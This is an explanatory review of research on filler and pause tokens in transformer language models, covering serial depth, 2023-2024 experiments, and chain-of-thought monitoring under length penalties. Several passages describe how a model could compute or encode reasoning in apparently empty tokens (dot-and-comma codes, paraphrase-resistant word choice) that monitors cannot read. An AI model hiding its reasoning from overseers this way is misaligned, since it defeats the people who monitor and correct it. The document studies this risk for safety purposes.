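# Filler and pause tokens as a substitute for written reasoning when AI models are trained to be brief

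## What a model computes at each token, and why an empty token can help

A filler token is a piece of text, such as a dot, that comes between a question and a language model's answer and carries no information about the question. Language models answer many hard questions better if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT). This helps partly because the model can use the intermediate results it has written in later steps. But a model also performs a fixed amount of computation for every token it processes, whatever the token is, and some models answer more accurately after a row of dots than they do immediately. This matters for AI safety because people and other models check chains of thought for signs of trouble, which they can't do with a row of dots.

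### From text to the next token

Almost every large language model is a transformer, the standard architecture for such models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Qwen3-235B, the open-weight model used for the internal measurements in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), has 94 layers.

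In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to each position, and a feed-forward network then processes the result at that position alone. Both add their output to the position's vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector is a running sum of the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, a term that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

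Attention lets each position in the text look up information from earlier positions. Each layer computes a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. The value holds the information, and later positions use the key to find it. A later position computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and averages the values, weighted by how well each key matches. The computation at a position cannot depend on later positions, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows, and the software stores them for reuse in the KV cache.

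At the last position, the top of the stack produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software samples one token from those probabilities and appends it to the text, which completes one forward pass. The new token then enters the bottom of the stack like any other, and the next pass begins.

A model processes text in two phases. In prefill, it works through tokens that already exist, such as the user's question, and the hardware can compute each layer for all of them at once before moving to the next. In decode, the model generates new tokens one at a time, since each depends on the one before. Engineers also use "prefill" as a verb, meaning to write the opening of a model's response on its behalf. Researchers who study filler usually prefill the dots in this sense, so the model processes them all in parallel.

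### A hundred dots against a hundred words

When a model processes a filler dot, attention brings in information from the question, so the residual stream at the dot can come to hold, for example, a fact that the question asks for. The keys and values computed from that residual stream stay in the cache, where the model can use them when it produces the answer. As noted in a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, filler before the problem should therefore be useless, because nothing computed there can depend on the problem. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested this in *Reading Between the Dots* on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Accuracy rose when the filler came between the question and the answer, but not when it came before the question.

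If a model has 60 layers and the question is 50 tokens long, a model that answers immediately performs 50 × 60 = 3,000 layer computations before answering, counting one for each layer at each token. Putting 100 dots after the question adds 100 × 60 = 6,000 more, which triples the total.

Adding filler tokens does not lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. At any position, layer 21 works from what layer 20 produced there and at earlier positions. A result first computed at the third dot in layer 20 is therefore available at the fourth dot, or the hundredth, only from layer 21 upward. Each time a result passes to a later position, it uses up one of the model's 60 layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the possible routes as steps "up" through the layers or "right" to later tokens. In an ordinary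 transformer, a result can return to lower layers only through a token that the model has written.

When a model writes 100 tokens of reasoning instead of dots, each token it produces at the top layer is fed back in at the bottom layer. A result that took 60 layers to compute can then be the starting point for 60 more, so the longest chain of steps to the answer can reach about 6,000. Few real chains of thought come near that limit, since many of their words only serve grammar and carry no intermediate result. Written tokens also leave keys and values in the cache, as dots do, so they add the same width as dots and also add depth.

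Whether width is enough depends on the problem. In one question, Brauer and colleagues ask for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Suppose, for illustration, that retrieving a fact takes 25 layers and adding two numbers takes 15. The two retrievals are independent, so they can run in parallel at different positions, and the whole task needs 25 + 15 = 40 layers, which is under the ceiling of 60. A question that strings together four facts, where each lookup needs the result of the previous one, would take 100 layers, and adding dots would not reduce that number. A model could still answer it by writing down each fact as it goes. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, draw the same contrast between "wider" parallel computation from blank tokens and deeper sequential computation from a chain of thought,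 and the formal theory supports it.

The question about the sum of tungsten and carbon already supplies a dozen positions, but only the last has access to the whole question. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so at the word "tungsten" the model has not yet processed what follows. If the model must answer immediately, nearly all the work that depends on the complete question has to share one or two residual streams. Filler tokens add more streams for that work. There is no reason to expect a gain if the model already had enough streams or has not learned to use the extra ones.

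A model can also generate the dots itself during decoding, with one forward pass per dot. This takes as much time as writing words, but it doesn't add depth if the next token is certain to be a dot. Each dot is fed back in at the first layer, but it carries none of the results the model has computed. Those results stay in the cache at the layers that computed them, so the chain is still 60 steps long.

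Layers are a rough unit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replace them with a stricter one. They break the model's arithmetic into elementary operations on at most two numbers and count the longest path through them that does not pass through anything a person can read. They call this length the opaque serial depth. For the models of Google's Gemma 3 family they calculate upper bounds between 4,490 and 11,662. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a handy approximation for a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens:

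depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up, and the logarithms appear because adding *n* numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one number is left, takes about log₂ *n* rounds. For 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 60 × (52 + 10 + 17) = 4,740. If filler doubles the text to 2,048 tokens, the depth becomes 4,800. Under the stricter count, then, dots do add depth, but in this case about a thousand of them add only a little over one per cent.

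The ceiling depends on the architecture, and some newer designs raise it. A looped transformer runs its layers several times before it produces a token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 uses Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a hidden state from token to token, and Sheffield and colleagues rate its depth as moderately higher than that of a standard transformer. The design that matters most for filler is a looped model in which early passes at one token can use cached results from later passes at previous tokens. In that design, the chain of hidden computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so filler tokens would add depth as well as width.

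Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of model they are using. Some press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that its computation could still be two or three times as deep as that of OpenAI's other recent models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

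### Which tokens count as empty

Experiments compare filler with two alternatives. In the CoT condition, the model reasons in writing and then answers. In the no-CoT condition, it must answer without first writing any reasoning. Experimenters enforce this by switching off the model's reasoning mode or by writing the word "Answer:" at the start of its response. The uplift from filler is the gain in accuracy over the no-CoT condition. Baherwani and colleagues warn that this uplift is weaker evidence of extra computation than it looks, because added tokens also shift the positions of everything after them and change the pattern of attention, and a familiar sequence can cue the model to behave in a certain way.

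Filler tokens in the narrow sense are ordinary vocabulary entries, such as dots or the numbers in a count, that appeared as normal text in the model's training data. A pause token is a special entry that developers add to the vocabulary and train the model to use for extra computation. In complexity theory, padding means blank symbols appended to the input. Authors do not use these three terms consistently. London and Kanade, for example, call a plain row of dots pause tokens.

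Researchers also differ on how empty a token must be. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, work mainly with repeated dots but would also count a passage of "Lorem ipsum" or a repetition of the user's question, so long as the string takes little computation to produce. Baherwani and colleagues are stricter and require the same fixed sequence for every question. That rightly rules out repeating the question because a second copy, unlike a row of dots, lets the model process the first half of the question again with the second half already in context.

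The strict rule matters most when the model generates the filler. If the model can stop after any number of dots from 1 to 128, its choice can encode seven bits, enough to record a two-digit intermediate result. If it can choose between a dot and a comma at each of 100 positions, it can record 100 bits. These tokens look empty to a reader, but they carry information about the problem back to the first layer. They are therefore an encoded chain of thought and provide the same kind of serial depth. An experimenter can rule this out by fixing the sequence and its length in advance, but nobody does this by default in a deployed model.

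The depth measure would not detect a code of dots and commas either, because it would still count the code as readable text. Sheffield and colleagues treat a written token as readable if it got its meaning from the model's original training on human text, even if later training has made the model's reasoning illegible in practice. They chose this definition so that developers can work out a model's depth before training it.

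### Monitors and length penalties

A monitor is a person or a model that reads another model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing and why. Companies that deploy AI agents now use monitors routinely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes misalignment monitoring of all the model's tool-using work for outside customers. Inside the company, the monitoring covers complete records of what the model does, including its chains of thought, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the internal system pages staff who can stop a task. The case for relying on written reasoning rests largely on the limit to how many dependent steps a model can carry out in one forward pass. If a harmful plan takes more steps than that, some of them have to pass through the text, where a monitor might find them. The case is weaker for anything a model can do in parallel.

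The length of the text depends on training. OpenAI and other developers teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a grader scores each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, reasoning can grow very long, and every token takes computing time and makes the user wait. A length penalty lowers the reward for longer responses, so a correct answer after 500 tokens of reasoning scores higher than the same answer after 5,000. Baherwani and colleagues also point to the commercial interest in short outputs, and expect developers to train future models explicitly for computation that does not appear in the text.

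So developers have a reason to shorten the text that monitors depend on. Some of what a length penalty removes is surely repetition that neither the model nor the monitor needs. Some of it may be steps that the model does need, and then the computation has to happen elsewhere or accuracy suffers. It could happen during filler tokens, though these wouldn't obviously reduce the penalty, since a penalty on every generated token counts a dot the same as a word. Dots that a developer places in the prompt aren't penalized. Could this kind of training lead a model to replace steps that a monitor can read with tokens that supply computation but contain no readable reasoning?

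## 2023: Trained pause tokens help a little, and dots do nothing for commercial models

A length penalty can only push a model from written steps to filler if filler helps the model. In 2023, almost every test on existing models suggested that it didn't. Researchers ran most of those tests for a different purpose, to find out why a chain of thought improves answers. The words might matter because they record intermediate results, or the model might benefit mainly from the additional computation that any extra tokens would bring.

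### Dots in place of reasoning

Wei, Wang and colleagues had already tried to separate the two explanations in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They used two Google models, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and PaLM with 540 billion. Before answering, the models had to write a row of dots, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, accuracy was about the same with the dots as without them, whereas written reasoning more than doubled PaLM's score. The dots didn't help even though their number varied with the problem and so could carry a little information about the solution. Because of that information, the dots would fail the strict test of emptiness that Baherwani and colleagues apply.

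In July 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, ran a broader version of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to know when written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. If the gain from a chain of thought came from silent computation, a monitor could read every word and still miss the steps that decided the answer.

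The researchers tested a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters, trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's responses supply the reward. They took questions from eight multiple-choice benchmarks and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. They then replaced the reasoning with repeated filler tokens, each made up of a space and three full stops. For each question, they increased the number of filler tokens in steps of five, from zero up to the length of the longest chain collected.

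Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight benchmarks. It fell slightly on some, such as TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because long rows of dots were unlike anything in the model's training. Lanham and colleagues concluded that models do not use the extra computation for helpful unstated reasoning.

However, a chain of thought produced a large gain on only one of the eight benchmarks, so dots had little to match on the others. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent. On the other seven it added less than 5 points, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy by nearly 5. The model already scored 96 per cent on the easier of two school science tests without any reasoning. Algebra problems like AQuA's tend to need one step after another, which filler can't supply.

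The prompt may also have reduced the difference between using dots and using none. A further message followed the reasoning or the dots, asking for the single most likely answer. Even without dots, the baseline model therefore processed about two dozen uninformative tokens between the question and its answer, which would already be enough if a model needs only a few extra positions.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the reasoning contained hidden information. One reason they gave for suspecting this was that if RLHF rewards correct answers and implicitly penalizes long ones, a model might learn to encode information in its choice of words. They had a language model paraphrase the reasoning without seeing the question, which should destroy any information encoded this way. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the benchmarks, so the model they tested was probably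 not relying on it.

### GPT-4's gain on word problems

Sachan (2023), working at Redwood Research, tested more models in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* and had them write the filler themselves. Each prompt contained three solved examples in which a count up to some number, or the first letters of the alphabet, came between the question and the answer. Sachan also tried rows of dots and stock openings such as "Hmm", but dropped them after poor early results.

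GPT-4 attempted four kinds of maths problem: GSM8K, the next term of a quadratic sequence, the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and sums of 10 to 15 small numbers. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 attempted some of these. Filler did not improve their results, and they often made mistakes in the filler itself, for instance by skipping a number while counting to 20.

GPT-4 did no better with filler on quadratic sequences. Its results for common divisors and addition were noisy, though Sachan saw a weak improvement on addition. With filler, its accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 10 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant, and a slightly different prompt produced a similar gain.

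If filler works by adding parallel computation, it should help more with finding a common divisor than with word problems, but the gain appeared on word problems. To find a common divisor, early layers could assign a different candidate to each filler token, middle layers could test all the candidates at once, and later layers could pick the largest one that works. Sachan noted that word problems mostly need steps in sequence, which makes it harder to see how filler could help. Sachan was also surprised by the size of the gain, since 10 points is a large improvement on GSM8K.

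In the discussion under the post, a reader suggested two ways the filler might have helped without doing any useful computation. The reader noted that GPT-4's training had included GSM8K and that RLHF might have damaged its performance on such problems, in which case a strange string of letters or numbers could push the model out of the habits RLHF had taught it. The reader also suggested that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and that strange text reaches the stronger ones. Sachan doubted the first explanation because GPT-3.5 and Claude had gone through similar training and showed no such effect. He doubted the second because a 10-point gain from better routing would mean that GPT-4 normally routed ordinary maths problems very badly.

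A later test found no general ability in GPT-4 to use filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave it 907 fairly easy competition problems, with and without a count to 300 before the answer. Accuracy was 16.9 per cent with the count and 16.6 per cent without, a difference well within chance. On generated arithmetic problems, accuracy was 10.3 per cent with a count to 100 and 10.5 per cent without. Greenblatt did not use GSM8K and supplied the count in the prompt, so this isn't a direct replication. I think a quirk of GSM8K or of the prompt best explains the two results together, but nobody has established the cause.

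Sachan also tested the GPT-3 family on 13 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that often need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy can hide small improvements, so this time Sachan measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. Filler did not help either. Sachan later thought that choosing these tasks was probably a mistake, since they depend on serial steps and leave little to do in parallel.

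### Training a model to pause

The models in these tests had never been trained to use filler. In October, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, trained models to use it in *Think Before You Speak*. *Memory Transformer* (Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues, 2020) had already placed trainable memory tokens in front of the input to store information about the whole text, with a gain of about one point on a standard translation score. Goyal and colleagues placed their blank tokens after the question to give the model more computation.

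The researchers used a single pause token, and training adjusts its vector along with the model's other parameters. The token makes the model only about a millionth larger, so extra parameters can't explain much of any gain. The researchers append a fixed number of copies to the question, and the software ignores the model's predictions until the last pause, where it starts reading the answer. Like a row of dots, the pauses therefore add parallel computation but no sequential steps.

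In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in general text, using 200 billion tokens from C4, a collection of English web pages. Such text has no marked point where an answer begins, so the researchers inserted pauses at random positions, equal in number to a tenth of the sequence length. They did not train the model to predict the pauses. Models with and without pauses processed the same total number of tokens, so those with pauses trained on about 10 per cent less real text. In finetuning, a shorter second stage of training on one particular task, the researchers put 10 or 50 pauses after each question, and they used the same number when they tested the model.

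Goyal and colleagues compared models trained with pauses in neither stage, in finetuning only, in pretraining only, and in both. They tested models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on nine tasks. The table gives the 1-billion-parameter model's average scores over five finetuning runs. Where they tried both 10 and 50 pauses, it shows the better result.

| Task | No pauses | Finetuning only | Pretraining only | Both stages |
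|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SQuAD (answers from a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
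| PhysicalIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

With pauses in both stages, the model beat standard training on eight of the nine tasks. The researchers report gains of 18 points on SQuAD, slightly less than the difference between the averages in the table, and 8 points on CommonSenseQA. The other gains are much smaller. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about as large as the variation between finetuning runs, and choosing the better of two pause counts slightly inflates the result. Even with pauses, the model solved fewer than one in ten of the GSM8K word problems.

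The large gain on SQuAD seems to come from computation at the pauses, not just from pretraining that produced a better model. The model pretrained with pauses scored only 38.4 when it was finetuned and tested without them. A model pretrained and finetuned with pauses also got much worse when the researchers removed them all at test time, though with half the usual number it still did better than the standard model.

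Adding pauses only in finetuning gave mixed results. About five tasks improved, mostly by a point or two, while the GSM8K score fell to 6.9 with 10 pauses and 6.5 with 50. Goyal and colleagues suspect that standard pretraining strongly biases a model towards quick computation, and that a short finetuning stage can't undo this. They also gave the standard model, which had no pause training, 10 or 50 full stops at test time and found no gain. Lanham and colleagues had found the same with a much larger model.

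The best number of pauses depended on the task. On GSM8K, 10 worked best and 50 brought the score back almost to the baseline, while SQuAD did better with 50. The 130-million-parameter model benefited less than the larger one, even though a small model might seem to have the most to gain from extra computation. It improved on six tasks, compared with eight for the larger model, and showed no gain on SQuAD. The researchers guess that a small model lacks the capacity to use the new positions for enough different computations.

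Filler before the question is useless as a rule, but one of their checks appears to be an exception. When Goyal and colleagues moved the pauses to the front, the model with pauses in both stages still scored 34.5 on CommonSenseQA, almost the same as with pauses at the end, and 44.0 on SQuAD. This is probably because they let every position in the input attend to every other on these tasks, including later ones, so a pause at the front could still draw on the question. This also made the baseline harder to beat than it would be in a commercial chatbot, since every token of the question could already attend to the whole question.

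Running a model with pauses takes little extra computation. By the researchers' estimate, adding 10 pauses to a 100-token input takes roughly as much arithmetic as adding two layers to the 24-layer model, and the hardware can process the pauses in parallel. Pretraining takes much more computation, and a developer would have to repeat it with pauses to get most of the benefit. If the same held for larger models, they were unlikely to learn to use pauses by accident during a late stage of training, such as one with a length penalty. But Goyal and colleagues had tried only two small models, and their finetuning taught the models to give correct answers after a fixed delay, without rewarding them for finding their own way to be brief.

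### What the failures could not show

By the end of this period, the common view was that filler does nothing for commercial models. Pfau and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that such models do not benefit from it on common question-answering and maths benchmarks. They gave Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 as examples and did not mention GPT-4's gain on GSM8K. The view lasted until December 2025, when Greenblatt found gains in many newer models.

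They were more careful about the cause. Transformers might be unable to use filler, or they might be able to but never learn to in ordinary training. The models might need to be larger, or filler might not help with the problems the researchers chose. The tests on commercial models could not distinguish between these explanations, because they only measured finished models' scores on familiar benchmarks.

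The results from pause training count against the first explanation, because the 1-billion-parameter model was a fairly standard transformer and learned to use blank tokens. They also make a lack of suitable training look likely, at least at that size. The results may not hold for a model a hundred times larger, though, and nobody had pretrained a commercial model with pauses to find out.

The evidence on whether scale helps was thin and mixed. GPT-4 was the only commercial model to show any gain, and the larger of the two pause-trained models benefited on more tasks. But the GPT-3 family showed no improvement with size, and the reader who discussed GPT-4's result with Sachan thought Claude 2 was too close to GPT-4 in ability for scale to explain the difference. Pfau and colleagues warned against assuming that larger models would also fail.

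Accuracy can also stay flat if the extra positions help a model but the unfamiliar text distracts it by about as much. The slight losses in Lanham and colleagues' test and the counting errors in Sachan's make some distraction plausible, but neither experiment measured it separately.

The choice of problems was probably the easiest thing to improve, because hardly any of the tasks apart from common divisors had an obvious solution that a model could spread across many tokens at once. Sachan mentioned that Oam Patel had trained a toy transformer on that task and seen a significant improvement from filler, but was unsure whether the result would replicate.

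## 2024: Small transformers learn to solve a problem over a row of dots

Most of the benchmarks that researchers tried in 2023 involved little work that a model could do in parallel. Pfau and colleagues, at New York University, instead built a problem that splits into many independent pieces. Their April 2024 paper, *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, reported that small transformers could learn to solve it over a row of dots. These models reached 100 per cent accuracy on inputs where models that had to answer immediately did little better than guessing. The skill was hard to teach, because the dots helped only when the training data also contained written solutions of a particular kind.

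The researchers trained their models from scratch to find out which problems filler can help a model solve and what training data would teach a model to use it.

### Three inputs that sum to zero

The main problem is a version of 3SUM, a standard computer science exercise in deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Here each input is a short string of digits. Strings are added digit by digit modulo 10, which means keeping only the last digit of each sum and carrying nothing over, so 7 + 5 gives 2. The correct answer is "True" if three different inputs sum to zero in every digit, and "False" otherwise.

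For example, the list might contain four two-digit inputs: A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. The method that suits filler starts with the six pairs, and each pair's sum determines which third input would bring the total to 00. One could also check all four triples directly.

| Dot | Pair | Sum | Third input needed | In the list? |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | A + B | 11 | 99 | no |
| 2 | A + C | 74 | 36 | no |
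| 3 | A + D | 28 | 82 | no |
| 4 | B + C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

The answer is True, because B, C and D sum to 00. This triple appears three times in the table, once for each of its pairs.

A transformer can work through the whole table in three layers if it has a dot for each row. In one layer, the fourth dot attends to B and C, and its residual stream then holds their sum, 83. In the next layer, the same dot attends to the whole list to look for 27 and finds it at D. The other five dots do the same for their own pairs in parallel. In a third layer, the position that produces the answer attends to all six dots and checks whether any found a match.

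The dots help because attention compares positions two at a time, while 3SUM involves three inputs at once. Once a dot holds the sum of two inputs, the model only has to compare that dot with each possible third input. No dot depends on another dot's result, so the chain of dependent steps stays at three layers however long the list is. The number of dots grows with the list, though. A list of 12 inputs has 66 pairs and 220 triples, and a list of 14 has 91 pairs and 364 triples.

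The dots are identical, so the model has to use each dot's position to match it to a pair. Pfau and colleagues made this easier by adding extra information about position to the sequences. They also fed in each input as a single vector instead of a string of digit tokens, which kept the experiment within their computing budget.

### With dots and without

The model was a scaled-down version of Llama, Meta's open-weight transformer, with 34 million parameters, 4 layers and 6 attention heads. The researchers trained it from random parameters on 10 million examples and tested it on 2,000 others.

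Half of the training sequences contained a written chain of thought that listed the pairs in order with their sums. In simplified form, the chain for the list above is "11 74 28 83 37 90", followed by "True". In the other half, a dot replaced each token of the chain. The researchers then tested the model only on sequences with dots. For comparison, they trained other models for five times as many steps on questions followed immediately by the answer.

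The models learned the task with or without dots when given six inputs of three digits each. As the number of inputs grew, the models without dots fell behind. At 12 inputs, the models with dots still scored 100 per cent, while those without scored about 66 per cent, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random.

A 12-input problem takes up more than 150 tokens, most of them dots. If a four-layer model needs that many before filler helps most, a model with a hundred layers might need an impractical number. To see whether harder problems would need fewer tokens, the researchers kept the lists short and gave each input more digits. With 8 inputs, a gap between filler and immediate answers appeared once each input had six digits, and with 10 inputs three digits were enough. The researchers still expected adding whole numbers to be too simple for large models to benefit from filler. That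 now looks doubtful, since Brauer and colleagues found in 2026 that dots help two large models with tasks such as solving systems of equations.

In the comparison at 12 inputs, only the models with dots had also seen written solutions, five million of them, which might explain part of the gap. Pfau and colleagues partly dealt with this in the experiments with more digits, where the comparison models also saw written chains in half of their training data, and a gap still appeared. But at least some of those chains used a method that is harder to carry out in parallel, so they may have been less useful for training.

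### Taking dots away from a frozen model

A model could score 100 per cent on problems with dots without using the dots. To test whether the dots mattered, Pfau and colleagues took a model that had learned 14-input problems with 184 dots, about two for each pair of inputs. They froze everything except the last attention layer, which they retrained to give the answer from fewer dots. The frozen layers could not adapt, so any useful information at the dots had to come from what the model had already learned to compute there.

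Accuracy rose steadily as the retrained layer got access to more dots, reaching 98 per cent with 60 per cent of them. This fits the pairwise method. Each pair needs only one sum, so a model that uses this method efficiently should need only about half of its dots.

The retrained layer might have been doing some of the computation itself. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with a model trained on much easier problems, each with 10 one-digit inputs, which a model can solve without filler. In that test, the retrained layer reached 100 per cent accuracy with only 2 per cent of the dots, the smallest share they tried. If retraining alone caused accuracy to climb with the number of dots, it should have climbed the same way here. The slow climb on the harder problem is therefore good evidence that the dots held partial results that the answer depended on.

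### When the instruction comes last

The second task, 2SUM-Transform, imitates a long document followed by a question. The model has to count the pairs of inputs that sum to zero, which a transformer can do easily without filler. To make the task harder, the researchers disguised the inputs by shifting every digit. They used ten sets of shifts, and only the last token of the question showed which set applied, so the model could do little useful work while it read the inputs.

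The written solutions repeat each disguised input, followed by its true value. In one of the researchers' examples, 17 stands for 08 and 84 for 73. The filler version replaces each true value with a dot but still repeats the disguised inputs.

The best of five runs scored 95.1 per cent with a chain of thought, 93.6 per cent with filler, and 78.7 per cent with neither. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63 per cent. Filler gave about nine tenths of the benefit of written reasoning. The researchers report the best run because results varied a lot between runs.

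This filler repeats the inputs, so it isn't empty by the strict standard that Baherwani and colleagues apply, and the gain doesn't come from blank positions alone. 3SUM gives cleaner evidence about dots, while this result is more relevant to a model that restates the user's question before answering.

### Why the dots are hard to teach

Pfau and colleagues then removed the written solutions and trained models on 14-input problems with dots alone. Accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent from all three random starting points, no better than in models without filler. The models had the same layers and row of dots as before, and a working method existed, but the models did not learn it.

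This is because training compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that actually comes next. In a written chain, if the model predicts 82 for the sum of B and C and the correct token is 83, training corrects the error at that position. In a row of dots, the correct next token is always another dot. The model soon learns to predict dots perfectly, and from then on it learns nothing about sums from those predictions.

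The only remaining guidance is the final True or False. The model would have to learn from that one word which pair belongs to which dot, how to add modulo 10, how to search for a third input, and how to combine the results. Most of these parts help little until the others work, so a small improvement in one may hardly change the answer.

Mixing in written chains solves this problem for 3SUM. To predict the written sums, the model has to learn to compute them at the right positions. Each sum depends only on the original inputs, so the same computation still works when dots replace the chain. Pfau and colleagues call such chains parallelizable.

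People usually reason differently, using what they have found so far to decide what to try next. To imitate this, the researchers wrote a second kind of solution, which they call instance-adaptive. It checks the triples one digit position at a time and drops a triple as soon as its digits in one position don't sum to zero.

In the paper's example, the inputs are A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. The first digits of A, B and C sum to 10, which counts as 0, so the chain includes this triple and then its second digits. These sum to 12, which counts as 2, so the triple fails. The chain omits ABD and ACD because they fail on the first digit. BCD passes on both digits, so the answer is True.

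This saves writing, but it makes each step depend on earlier ones. Whether a given position in the chain checks BCD or another triple depends on how many triples have already passed the first test. A written chain can pass those results on, but with dots all the positions must start at the same time, before there are any results to determine which triple each should check.

The researchers trained models on an equal mixture of instance-adaptive chains and dots, for twice as many passes through the data as with the parallelizable chains. In eight of nine runs, the models did no better with dots than models without filler. In the ninth, on lists of 10 inputs, accuracy was above 95 per cent, but it was still 93 per cent with only a tenth of the dots, so the model was hardly using them. 3SUM could still be solved in parallel, but none of the models invented the pairwise method needed to do so,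 having seen only demonstrations of a different one.

London and Kanade met the same obstacle a year later with parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Their two-layer transformers never beat chance at any length when trained only on the final answer, with or without pause tokens. They then followed Pfau and colleagues and gave each pause its own target. The first pause had to indicate whether the string contained at least one 1, the second whether it contained at least two, and so on. The model can work out all of these at once. With these targets, models with pauses learned parity on strings of 100 digits. Models without pauses had dropped to chance by that length, even though they too had received a target at every position.

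These models learned to use blank tokens only after researchers who already knew a parallel solution demonstrated it in training. Goyal and colleagues' pause-trained model is a partial exception, since it improved on SQuAD without such demonstrations. However, its pretraining included pauses throughout, and each real token after a pause provided some feedback.

### Reading the steps under the dots

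If training with written chains teaches a model to carry out the same steps while processing dots, those steps might be recoverable. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for them in a 34-million-parameter model of the same design, also trained on 3SUM. In the first two layers, the model's provisional predictions at the dots were mostly numbers from the problem and its intermediate steps. The dot became the leading prediction only in the third and fourth layers. Even in the final layer, the second-ranked prediction was often the number that the written chain would have contained. When Bharadwaj replaced each dot with this second-ranked prediction, the final answers stayed the same.

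This is weaker evidence about hidden reasoning than it seems. Bharadwaj used lists of only seven inputs, and Pfau and colleagues' models could solve six-input lists of the same kind without dots, so the model may not have needed the numbers under the dots to find the answer. Half of the training sequences also had written chains where the dots would be, so the second choices could partly come from those.

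A reader of Bharadwaj's blog post, *understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*, also objected that each dot had replaced exactly one token of the chain, so nothing in the training pushed the model to change how it computed the steps or to make them harder to read. The reader proposed replacing two or more written tokens with a single dot to see how far this would distort the steps. A length penalty would push the model towards that kind of compression.

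### Could the model have managed without dots?

In the experiments, small transformers learned 3SUM over dots, while similar models without dots did not learn it in five times as many training steps. Pfau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a transformer without dots cannot solve these problems.

They take it from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), who studied a close relative of 3SUM called Match3 in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*. They proved that a single attention layer cannot solve Match3 efficiently. As the list grows, the layer needs more attention heads or longer vectors. For transformers with several layers, they offered only a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. Later work supports the conjecture but does not prove it. In *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025), standard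 attention did worse on Match3 than two designs built to handle three items at once, and it still did worse when the researchers added layers and training data.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't explain a failure at 12 inputs. Pfau and colleagues use Sanford and colleagues' work to make a rough estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters might have the capacity to solve 3SUM for lists of up to 10,000 inputs. They call this figure unrealistic because it doesn't account for the limits of learning. The failure at 12 inputs may also be a failure of learning, in which case the dots made a solution easier to find rather than making one possible.

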